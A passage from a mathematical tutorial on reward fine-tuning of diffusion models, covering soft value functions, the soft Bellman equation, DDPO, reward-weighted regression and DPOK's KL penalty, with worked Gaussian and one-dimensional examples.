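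The one-dimensional Gaussian example has a simple soft value function. There $p_\text{pre}$ is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the reward is $r(x)=x$, and $\beta = 0.5$. Write the noisy state as $x_t = a\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,\epsilon$, where $a$ rises from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the clean sample. Given $x_t$, the clean value is Gaussian with mean $a x_t$ and variance $1-a^2$. The average of an exponential under a Gaussian has a standard formula, which gives

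$$V_t(x_t) = a\,x_t + \frac{1-a^2}{2\beta}.$$

Only the first term depends on $x_t$. Multiplying the bell curve by $e^{a x_t/\beta}$ moves its centre to $a/\beta$, so $p^*_t = \mathcal{N}(a/\beta,\,1)$. With $\beta=0.5$, the tilted mean is 0 at pure noise ($a=0$), 1 at $a=0.5$ and 2 at the end ($a=1$). Adding noise to the final target $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ gives the same answer.

### Choosing the next state

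These formulas give the target distribution of the noisy states, but a sampler also needs a rule for moving from one state to the next. We can derive this rule by solving the one-step problem with a KL penalty at each step, working backwards from the end of the trajectory.

Suppose the sampler has reached $x_1$ and has one step left. The pretrained model would draw $x_0$ from $p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid x_1)$. A tuned model may use another distribution, with a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence from the pretrained one. This is the original problem with $p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid x_1)$ as the prior, so the best choice is $p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid x_1)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$, normalised. The best attainable score, $V_1(x_1)$, is $\beta$ times the log of the normalising constant.

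One step earlier, at $x_2$, the sampler faces the same problem again, except that arriving at $x_1$ is now worth $V_1(x_1)$. Repeating the argument for every step gives

$$p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = p_\text{pre}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\frac{e^{V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\beta}}{e^{V_t(x_t)/\beta}},$$

$$V_t(x_t) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_\text{pre}\big[e^{V_{t-1}(x_{t-1})/\beta}\,\big|\,x_t\big], \qquad V_0 = r.$$

The ideal step is the pretrained step, reweighted by the soft value of the state it reaches. The second line is the *soft Bellman equation*. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), Uehara, Zhao and colleagues take it from the general theory of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) derives a version that also allows rewards at intermediate steps. In a later tutorial,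 *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), Uehara, Zhao and colleagues call $V_t$ a look-ahead function and treat guidance and particle samplers as different ways to approximate the same reweighted step.

The lighthouse pictures, with rewards of 0 for photographs, 1 for watercolours and 2 for engravings, make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that halfway through denoising every picture is either a pattern of lines or a pattern of soft patches. With $\beta=1$ the values are:

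| Halfway state | Pretrained share | What it becomes | Soft value | Tilted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 10% | 1/2 engravings, 1/2 watercolours | 1.62 | 28.9% |
| Patches | 90% | 7/9 photographs, 2/9 watercolours | 0.32 | 71.1% |

The ideal sampler enters the "lines" state 28.9% of the time instead of 10%, and from there it draws an engraving 73.1% of the time instead of 50%. Engravings therefore make up 28.9% × 73.1% = 21.1% of its samples, which is their share of the tilted distribution. Some of the tilt has to happen while the picture is still noisy, because a sampler that reweighted only the final step would still enter "lines" 10% of the time and would produce only 7.3% engravings.

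Multiplying the step formula over a whole trajectory cancels every intermediate value and leaves $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}/e^{V_T(x_T)/\beta}$. The starting noise therefore also needs reweighting by $e^{V_T(x_T)/\beta}$, unless the finished image is independent of that noise. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) shows that omitting this correction biases the result.

With that correction, the tilt multiplies the probability of a trajectory by $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}/Z$, which depends only on the trajectory's last image. Trajectories that lead to the same image therefore keep their pretrained proportions, as Uehara and colleagues prove in their paper on entropy-regularised control. The ideal model makes more engravings, but it reaches each one by the same routes as before. The KL divergence between whole trajectories equals the KL divergence between finished images, because the ideal and pretrained models differ only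 in how often they produce each image.

### What happens to the score

Taking logarithms of $p^*_t$ and differentiating removes $Z$ and splits the ideal score into two parts:

$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x_t) = \nabla\log p_t(x_t) + \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V_t(x_t).$$

The pretrained network already supplies the score of $p_t$, so reward tuning has to add the gradient of the soft value $V_t$, which points towards noisy states that tend to denoise into higher-reward samples. In the reverse SDE, the drift becomes $f - g^2\big(\nabla\log p_t + \nabla V_t/\beta\big)$ and the noise term is unchanged. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this continuous-time result rigorously and extends it to penalties other than the KL divergence.

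The same correction appears in a sampler with finite steps. Over a small step, $V_{t-1}$ is nearly linear, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its variance. The mean moves from $\mu_\text{pre}$ to about $\mu_\text{pre} + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla V_{t-1}/\beta$. This is convenient because reward tuning can change only the means of a standard diffusion sampler's Gaussians. If the steps are large, $V_{t-1}$ may curve noticeably within one of them, in which case the ideal step is no longer Gaussian and no choice of mean reproduces it exactly.

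This construction is called *Doob's h-transform*. It weights each complete path of a random process according to how the path ends, and finds the step-by-step rule that generates paths with those weights. Here $h$ is the expected final weight from the current state, $e^{V_t/\beta}$, and the new rule multiplies each original step probability by the ratio of $h$ after the step to $h$ before it. For example, suppose we toss a fair coin three times and assign weight 1 if at least two tosses land heads and 0 otherwise. Before the first toss, $h$ is 1/2. It becomes 3/4 after a head and 1/4 after a tail. The transformed first toss therefore lands heads with probability $\tfrac12\times\tfrac34\div\tfrac12 = \tfrac34$, which matches the fact that three of the four sequences with at least two heads start with a head. Reward tilting replaces the 0-or-1 weight with a graded one, $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$.

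Another way to see the correction is through the network's prediction of the clean image. A well-trained diffusion model predicts the average $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]$ of the clean images compatible with the noisy one. Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, prove that under the tilted target each of those images carries an extra weight of $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$. The ideal prediction is thus a reward-weighted average:

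$$\mathbb{E}^*[x_0\mid x_t] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[x_0\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\mid x_t\big]}.$$

In the Gaussian example, the pretrained prediction is $a x_t$ and the ideal one is $a x_t + 2(1-a^2)$. At pure noise, where $a=0$, the tilt raises the prediction from 0 to 2, the mean of the target. The two predictions agree at the end of denoising, where $a=1$, because $x_t$ already determines the clean sample.

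Uehara and colleagues warn that adding the gradient of the reward itself, $\nabla r(x_t)/\beta$, to the score is justified only at the clean end, where $V_0=r$. In the Gaussian example, the correct addition is $a/\beta = 2a$, which starts near zero, but the reward gradient adds a constant 2 at every noise level. Solving the SDE for the mean of the samples over a long noise schedule then gives 4 instead of 2. The resulting distribution, $\mathcal{N}(4,1)$, is the correct target for $\beta=0.25$, so a developer who made this mistake would in effect have halved the KL weight without knowing it.

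### Scoring the predicted clean image

A better and very common shortcut scores the network's prediction of the clean image:

$$V_t(x_t) \approx r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big), \qquad \hat x_0(x_t) = \mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t] = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Evaluating the reward at $\hat x_0$ takes one call to the network and one to the reward function. It also avoids applying the reward function to a noisy sample, because $\hat x_0$ contains no added noise.

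In the Gaussian example, the shortcut gives $r(\hat x_0) = a x_t$, while the true value is $a x_t + (1-a^2)/(2\beta)$. The difference does not depend on $x_t$, so its gradient is zero and it cancels when the step is normalised. The shortcut therefore produces exactly the right samples.

That success depends on two features of the example. The reward is linear, so the reward of an average equals the average of the rewards, and the uncertainty about $x_0$ is equally wide at every $x_t$. Neither is true for real images. A very noisy picture might still become a dog or a cat, and $\hat x_0$ is then a blurred mixture of the two. The reward function is therefore scoring an image that the model would never produce as a finished sample.

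A one-dimensional case isolates the error. Let the data be −1 and +1, equally common, and let the reward be $r(x)=x^2$. Both data points have a reward of 1, so the tilted distribution equals the pretrained one at every $\beta$. The soft value is 1 for every noisy state, its gradient is zero, and the correct adjustment is none. The predicted clean value, however, is

$$\hat x_0(x_t) = \tanh\!\left(\frac{a\,x_t}{1-a^2}\right),$$

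which is 0 at $x_t=0$ and approaches ±1 far from it. The shortcut assigns the state $x_t=0$ a value of 0 and distant states a value near 1, and its gradient pushes noisy states away from zero.

The push can outweigh the pretrained score. At $a=0.5$ and $x_t=1$, the pretrained score is −0.94, which draws the state inwards. With $\beta=0.5$ the shortcut adds +1.03, so the sum points outwards. The reward $r(x) = -x^2$ has equally little effect on the target, but its shortcut pulls noisy states towards zero, the midpoint between the data points, where there are no data.

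When the two points are equally common, symmetry hides the shortcut's error, because half of the final samples still land on each side. Suppose instead that +1 makes up 80% of the data. The rewards are still equal, so the model should keep that proportion. But $\hat x_0$ is now positive at most noisy states, so raising $\hat x_0^2$ means moving towards +1. Even a small push raises the share of +1 above 80%, although the reward doesn't favour it.

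The fine-tuning tutorial by Uehara and colleagues explains that the shortcut replaces the distribution of possible clean images with a single point at its mean, which causes an error that collecting more samples does not average out. Mattar and Freedman avoid the blur by running the sampler to the end and scoring the resulting image. In the ±1 example, this always returns the correct value of 1. In general, though, a single completion gives the reward of only one possible outcome, and $V_t$ depends on all of them.

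### Why the soft value is hard to compute

Averaging $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$ over many completions from the same noisy state takes a lot of compute, because each completion runs all the remaining steps and the sampler needs a new average at each state. An accurate average also needs many completions, because the exponential makes a few high-reward images account for most of the total. At pure noise in the Gaussian example, estimating the average to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 5,400 completions with $\beta=0.5$ and about 890 million with $\beta=0.25$.

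Early states also carry little information about the final reward. Anil and colleagues studied a molecule generator whose reward was 1 for a stable molecule and 0 for an unstable one, and measured how much the reward varied among completions of the same state. The variance averaged 0.134 at the starting noise, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. Knowing the halfway state therefore reduced the variance by only about 2%, compared with 37% for the later state. Soft values differ little between early states as a result, and a model trained to estimate $V_t$ must learn these small differences from very noisy rewards.

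A developer can train a second network to estimate $V_t$, for instance by regressing $e^{r(x_0)/\beta}$ on the noisy state. Uehara and colleagues found that this can be numerically unstable when $\beta$ is small. For the starting noise, they recommend predicting $r(x_0)$ itself. They assume that the leftover variation in reward is the same everywhere, so that the prediction differs from the soft value only by a constant. This works in both the Gaussian and the ±1 examples. It fails to distinguish the state with a guaranteed reward of 1 from the state with an even chance of 0 or 2, because their average rewards are equal even though their soft values differ. This failure hardly matters when $\beta$ is large compared with the spread of rewards, where Lu gives the average reward as the leading approximation to the soft value.

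*Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) describes a recursive alternative based on the soft Bellman equation. It generates trajectories with the pretrained model and fits the value at each state to the estimated value at the next. The value network then learns from neighbouring steps instead of distant rewards, but errors in its estimates for nearly clean states can spread to noisier ones.

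Sampling from the reweighted step requires a normalising constant as well as a good estimate of $V_t$. This constant is another integral over all possible next states. The usual way to avoid computing it is the small-step approximation, but that requires the gradient of the estimate, which can be poor even when the network predicts values accurately.

DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO use policy gradients, which do not require $V_t$. Every step on a trajectory is credited with the reward of the finished image, which is a noisy but unbiased estimate of how good that step was. Averaged over many trajectories that share the same step, this reward approaches the expected reward after that step under the current model, which a value function would give directly.

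If the loop also subtracts $\beta$ from the reward for every nat by which a step departs from the pretrained one, the backward argument applies and the optimal steps are the reweighted steps $p^*(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$. A method can therefore aim for these steps without calculating the weights. The samples come from the current model, which produces more high-reward images as it improves, so the method doesn't depend on the pretrained model producing them by chance. In the Gaussian example, a sample from the fully tuned model has a reward of $x$ and a log-ratio to the pretrained model of $2x-2$. Its reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio is $x - 0.5(2x-2) = 1$, so every sample gives the same penalised reward at the optimum.

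The estimates are much noisier far from the optimum, because a step receives credit for the final reward even if it had almost no influence on it. PPO can use a learned value function as a baseline to reduce this noise. In their fine-tuning tutorial, Uehara and colleagues count it as an advantage of PPO that the value function is optional, because value functions are hard to learn in spaces as large as those of diffusion models.

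## How does DDPO turn denoising into reinforcement learning?

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) applies the policy gradient to individual denoising steps, whose probabilities are easy to compute, instead of to finished images, whose probabilities are intractable. Black and colleagues define the objective as the expected reward of the finished image:

$$J_\text{DDPO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x_0,c)\big],$$

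where the developer chooses the distribution of prompts $c$. This objective contains no KL term. The pretrained model supplies the initial weights and has no other role.

### The simpler alternative: reward-weighted regression

A simpler way to train on rewards is to keep the pretraining loss and give high-reward images more weight. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. People labelled about 27,000 of its images as good or bad matches for their prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. The diffusion model then trained on its own images, weighted by predicted reward, with an extra loss on pretraining images to keep the results natural. Human raters judged that the images matched their prompts better but had slightly lower quality. Lee and colleagues thought reinforcement learning might work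 better, partly because it generates new samples as the model changes, but they left it to future work because it usually needs a lot of tuning.

Black and colleagues compare DDPO with *reward-weighted regression* (RWR), which repeats this method over many rounds. Each round generates images, gives each one a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, and fits the model to the weighted set. A sparse variant keeps only the top tenth of images for each prompt.

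With exact likelihoods and a perfect fit, one round of RWR would produce the tilted distribution $p^*$, because RWR fits the model to pretrained samples weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. The next round would apply the same weights to samples that are already tilted, so $n$ rounds would be equivalent to one round with a KL weight of $\beta/n$. Black and colleagues used $\beta=5$, so five rounds would be equivalent to one round with $\beta=1$.

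A diffusion model's training loss, however, comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\text{bound} = \log p_\theta(x_0\mid c) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0,c)\big).$$

The last term is the divergence between the noisy images that the forward process makes from $x_0$ and those the model would have passed through to reach $x_0$. Training can therefore raise the bound by shrinking this divergence, without making the image more likely. The usual squared-error loss also drops the bound's weights for the different noise levels. Black and colleagues conclude that RWR optimises expected reward only very approximately when applied to diffusion models.

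### Denoising as a series of decisions

In reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process* specifies the states a learner can be in, the actions it can take, how each action changes the state, and the rewards. RWR and DDPO correspond to different decision processes for the same image generator:

| | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt $c$ | Prompt $c$, step $t$, noisy image $x_t$ |
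| Action | Finished image $x_0$ | Next image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ | $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Reward | $r(x_0,c)$ | $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, zero before it |

In DDPO, an episode starts with a random prompt $c$ and a sample of pure noise. At each step, the policy's action is $x_{t-1}$, which fully determines the next state, $(c,\,t-1,\,x_{t-1})$. The Gaussian noise that the sampler adds is therefore part of the action, so the action's probability density is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance.

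These step likelihoods are exact for the sampler that generates the images. A sampler that takes 50 coarse steps instead of 1,000 fine ones may follow the ideal reverse process less closely, but each step still has a known Gaussian density.

*Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning* (Fan and Lee, 2023) had introduced this decision process a few months earlier. Fan and Lee wanted good images in fewer steps, and their reward came from a critic network trained alongside the generator to tell its images from real ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, their sampler achieved a better FID in ten steps (2.28) than the original model did in 1,000 (3.03). Black and colleagues followed their derivation but allowed any reward function.

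### The score-function estimator

The derivation starts by writing the expected reward for one prompt as an integral over whole trajectories. Differentiating it and using $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ gives

$$\nabla_\theta \int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,r(x_0,c)\,dx_{0:T} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\big].$$

The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum over its steps plus a term for the starting noise, which doesn't depend on $\theta$. Writing $\ell_t = \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ for the log-probability of a single step, this leaves

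$$\nabla_\theta J_\text{DDPO} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_t\big].$$

Black and colleagues call the method based on this estimator DDPO-SF, for "score function". Here "score" means the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the network's weights, whereas a diffusion model's score is the gradient with respect to the image.

Write the sampled step as $x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta+\sigma_t\epsilon_t$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the noise that the sampler drew. The gradient of its log-probability is then

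$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}\epsilon_t.$$

The update moves each step's mean in the direction of the noise drawn at that step if the final image's reward is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Noise directions that had no effect on the reward cancel out when the updates are averaged over many trajectories.

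The estimator doesn't need the gradient of the reward, and it also avoids differentiating through the whole chain of denoising steps. Fan and Lee point out that differentiating through the chain takes a lot of memory and that the gradients can vanish or explode. However, the estimator gives a noisier estimate than differentiating through the chain would.

A one-dimensional sampler shows how noisy the gradient estimate can be. The sampler starts at zero and takes 50 steps. Each step adds Gaussian noise with variance 1/50 and a trainable shift, currently set to zero. The reward is the final position. Increasing any one shift raises the expected reward by the same amount, so the true gradient with respect to that shift is 1. The estimate from one trajectory has a standard deviation of about 7.1, because the reward also contains the noise from the other 49 steps. Averaging 256 trajectories reduces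 the standard deviation to about 0.45.

Fan and Lee reduced this noise by training a second network to predict the final reward from each noisy image, and using its prediction as the baseline. DDPO uses a simpler baseline, the average reward for the prompt, which is the same at every step of the trajectory. Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, where they trained robot controllers that generate each short sequence of movements by denoising. Their baseline depended only on the robot's situation, which they found more efficient and stable than also including the partly denoised movements.

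### Taking several updates from one batch

The score-function estimator allows only one update per batch. To take more, DDPO-IS ("importance sampling") applies PPO's probability ratio to each denoising step, with $\theta_\text{old}$ for the weights that generated the batch:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\text{DDPO} \approx \mathbb{E}_{\theta_\text{old}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}.$$

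An exact correction would also include the probability ratios of the trajectory's other steps. The product of 50 ratios can vary enormously, so DDPO uses only each step's own ratio. The formula is exact when $\theta=\theta_\text{old}$ and becomes less accurate as the weights move away from $\theta_\text{old}$. DDPO limits this movement by clipping each $\rho_t$, as PPO does.

### One round of training

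With the settings that Black and colleagues used for DDPO-IS, a round proceeds as follows:

1. The current model generates 256 images in 50 denoising steps each. The training program keeps the noisy images along the way and the log-probability of every step.
2. The reward function scores the 256 finished images.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for the image's prompt from each score and divides the result by that prompt's standard deviation. This gives the advantage, which replaces $r$ in the estimator.
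4. The program splits the images into four groups of 64 and makes one update with each group. An update adds up the gradients from all 50 steps of all 64 trajectories, or 3,200 steps in total.
5. The program discards the images, and the updated model generates the next batch.

The first group's ratios all equal 1 because the weights have not changed yet, so only later groups need the correction. The clip range is 0.0001, so an image with a positive advantage stops raising the probability of a step once $\rho_t$ exceeds 1.0001. Black and colleagues found they needed a much smaller range than is usual in reinforcement learning. At this rate, 50,000 images are enough for about 195 rounds and 780 updates.

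Normalising by prompt matters because some prompts score higher than others regardless of how well the model does. For example, a picture of a striped zebra probably makes a larger JPEG file than a picture of a whale in open water. When the reward favours small files, a single baseline for all prompts would make most whale pictures look like successes and most zebra pictures look like failures. In the runs with 398 prompts, a round of 256 images contained fewer than one image per prompt on average, so DDPO kept running averages for each prompt over earlier rounds.

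If a prompt's images all score nearly the same, dividing by the standard deviation turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, left out the division for this reason. They also dropped clipping and found that this hardly affected final performance in their setup.

DDPO uses classifier-free guidance throughout training. The training step computes $\mu_\theta$ from the same guided prediction as the sampler, so the likelihoods describe the guided sampler. In experiments with sparse RWR rather than DDPO, Black and colleagues found that if they trained only the prompt-conditioned prediction, image quality fell rapidly after the first round. They suspected that each update left the guidance weight badly calibrated, which spoiled the samples for the next round. Choi and colleagues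 later trained without guidance in either sampling or updates, which avoids the mismatch between the two and halves the compute needed to generate images.

### DDPO against reward-weighted regression

The 2023 experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared both versions of DDPO with both versions of RWR. The prompts for the two file-size rewards named 398 kinds of animal from the ImageNet dataset, and those for the aesthetic reward named 45 common animals. Black and colleagues measured progress against the number of images scored, because scoring often takes the most resources.

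Both versions of DDPO clearly beat both versions of RWR on all three rewards. DDPO-IS did slightly better than DDPO-SF, probably because it made four times as many updates. The model removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals when rewarded for smaller files, and added fine noise and sharp edges when rewarded for larger ones. With the aesthetic reward, its images changed from realistic pictures to artistic drawings.

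Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's advantage over RWR to the multi-step decision process, but the methods also differed in how often they collected new images. RWR generated 10,000 images per round and made 400 updates of 128 images each, so it used each image about five times. When Black and colleagues gave RWR smaller and more frequent batches, it improved up to a point and then got worse, never reaching DDPO's final reward. Collecting new images more often therefore explains some of the difference, but apparently not all of it.

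Later work casts doubt on the other part of the explanation, that exact step likelihoods are better than a bound for the whole image. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves that fitting DDPO's step likelihoods is equivalent to estimating the score from a noisy target, apart from errors due to the finite step size. This target is determined by the slightly less noisy image $x_{t-1}$ instead of the clean image $x_0$ used in pretraining. Both targets give the correct score on average, but the noisy one varies more. For a flow-matching model with 50 equal steps, the paper's formula implies that the noisy target's variance halfway through denoising is about 27 per coordinate, compared with 4 for the clean target.

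Their own method applies DDPO-style advantages to the ordinary pretraining loss. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached a higher PickScore in 28 GPU hours than Flow-GRPO, which uses step likelihoods as DDPO does, reached in 956. The runs also differed in other ways, including the use of guidance, so the noisy target may not explain the whole gap. Choi and colleagues isolated the effect better by comparing likelihood estimates under several policy-gradient losses. The choice of estimate mattered more than the choice of loss, and a bound computed from the finished image performed best. This bound also works with deterministic samplers and doesn't require storing the trajectory.

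These results make it unlikely that the bound was RWR's main weakness. The newer methods use a similar bound, but they subtract a baseline, so training pushes the model away from images with below-average rewards. RWR gives every image a weight of zero or more, so it never pushes the model away from an image, however poor. The 2023 comparison shows that DDPO as a whole outperformed RWR on these tasks, but it doesn't show that exact step likelihoods were the reason.

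### DDPO against guidance

Black and colleagues also compared DDPO with *universal guidance*, which leaves the weights unchanged and steers each denoising step with the gradient of the reward at the predicted clean image. For the prompt "wolf", the average aesthetic score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance, and 6.63 for DDPO after 20,000 scored images. Each average was over 50 images, with a standard error of at most 0.05, so the differences are unlikely to be chance. But the comparison used only one prompt and guidance settings recommended for a different task, so it is weak evidence about the two methods in general.

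Guidance took almost two minutes per image on an A100 GPU, compared with four seconds for the tuned model. But guidance needs no training, so it may still use less GPU time overall for someone who wants only a few images.

### Prompt alignment and unseen prompts

To reward images for matching their prompts, Black and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA was asked "what is happening in this image?", and the reward was the similarity in meaning between its answer and the prompt. Each prompt combined one of the 45 animals with one of three activities: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes.

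After training, the images matched their prompts much better. The original model never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on one of these prompts alone would probably have achieved nothing, because no sample would have earned a higher reward for the update to reinforce. Progress on other animals carried over to these prompts because all the prompts share one network.

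Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although style was not an explicit part of the reward. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may appear mostly as cartoons in the pretraining data, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. In the first case, sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would produce a similar drift, because making successful images more common also makes their usual style more common. In the second, the change is a mild form of reward hacking. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

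The effects extended to prompts outside the training set. The model tuned for aesthetic score improved almost as much on 38 new animals as on the original 45, and by less on 50 everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. The model tuned for prompt alignment also handled new combinations such as "a capybara washing dishes" and "a duck taking an exam", though the only evidence for new activities is sample images. Side effects such as the cartoon style could therefore also appear on prompts that the developer never checked.

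DDPO's objective has no KL term, so it does not discourage such changes. Instead, Black and colleagues manually selected the last saved version of each model before its images began to deteriorate. They referred readers to DPOK, developed at the same time, for a study of KL regularisation.

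## How does DPOK add a penalty for leaving the pretrained model?

DPOK (diffusion policy optimisation with KL regularisation) uses the same policy gradient as DDPO and adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) developed it independently of Black and colleagues, and treated denoising as the same series of decisions. They wanted to fix a known problem with Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted training, which made images match their prompts better but often gave them oversaturated colours or an unnatural look. Fan and colleagues worried that a model tuned on reward alone would overfit to the reward and lose more of its original skill than the reward justified.

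### The divergence they wanted and could not compute

DPOK's intended penalty is the KL divergence between the final-sample distributions of the fine-tuned and pretrained models, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid c)\big)$. Language-model developers penalise the divergence over the whole sequence of tokens because that sequence is the output. An image generator outputs only the last state of its trajectory, so there is no obvious reason to penalise it for reaching the same images through different intermediate states.

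Fan and colleagues penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' distributions over whole denoising trajectories. The KL between their distributions over final images is hard to compute because each model's probability for a finished image is an intractable integral. The trajectory KL can be computed, and it is never smaller than the final-image KL.

The proof has two steps, and the prompt is left out of the formulas to keep them short. First, split a trajectory into its final image $x_0$ and everything before it, $x_{1:T}$. The chain rule for KL divergence gives

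$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_{0:T})\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0)\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_0)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_0)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term is an average of divergences, so it cannot be negative, and so the trajectory KL is at least the final-sample KL. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which Lu states for observations of random objects. The chain rule also shows that the gap between the two KLs is the average difference between the paths the two models take to the same image.

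Second, apply the chain rule in the order in which the sampler works. Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so the starting terms cancel, and each later state depends only on the one before it. The log-ratio of the two trajectory probabilities is then a sum of log-ratios for single steps, and averaging it gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T})\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_{0:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_t)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\big)\Big].$$

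Song, Durkan and colleagues had used the same argument in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) to bound the divergence between real data and a model's samples. Fan and colleagues adapted it to compare two models.

DPOK trains only the means of the denoising steps, so the trained and pretrained models have the same variance at each step. Every term in the sum therefore follows the equal-variance formula, $\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_\text{pre}\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$.

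In the one-dimensional sampler from the discussion of DDPO, for example, each of the 50 steps has a noise variance of 1/50 and a trainable shift. The pretrained shifts are all zero, so the samples follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. If tuning sets every shift to 0.02, each step contributes $0.02^2/(2\times 0.02) = 0.01$ nats, for a total of 0.5 nats. The samples then follow $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$, whose divergence from the original distribution is also 0.5 nats, so the bound is exact in this case.

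The bound can also be very loose. If a single step makes the whole shift of 1 and the other 49 are unchanged, the samples still follow $\mathcal{N}(1,1)$, but the trajectory KL is 25 nats. If one step shifts by +1 and another by −1, the distribution of final samples does not change, but the trajectory KL is 50 nats. The penalty therefore depends on the changes at each step as well as on the final distribution, and for the same total shift it is smaller when the shift is spread over many steps.

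### The objective and the update

DPOK maximises

$$J_\text{DPOK}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}\left[w_r\,r(x_0,c) - w_{\mathrm{KL}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_\text{pre}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right],$$

with a reward weight $w_r = 10$ and a KL weight $w_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.01$ in the main experiments. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the optimum. Dividing by 10 gives a price of 0.001 units of reward per nat, or $\beta = 0.001$ in the notation of the tilted distribution. This is a weak penalty on paper, and the same value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common for language models.

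The gradient has two parts. For the reward, DPOK uses the same score-function estimator as DDPO. For the penalty, it differentiates each step's divergence directly, because the formula for that divergence is known. (The exact gradient of the penalty has a further term, which Fan and colleagues leave out to save computation.) Write the sampled step as $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta+\sigma_t\epsilon_t$. Its contribution to the update is

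$$\frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,(\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta)^{\top}\left[w_r\,r(x_0,c)\,\epsilon_t - w_{\mathrm{KL}}\,\frac{\mu_\theta-\mu_\text{pre}}{\sigma_t}\right].$$

The first term moves the mean towards noise that preceded a high reward. The second pulls the mean back towards its pretrained value, more strongly the further it has moved. The pull is zero at the start of training because the two models are identical. In the one-dimensional sampler, where the reward is the final position, the two terms balance when each shift equals $1/(50\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$, each shift is 0.04 and the shifts add up to 2, so training settles at $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, which is the reward-tilted distribution for that example.

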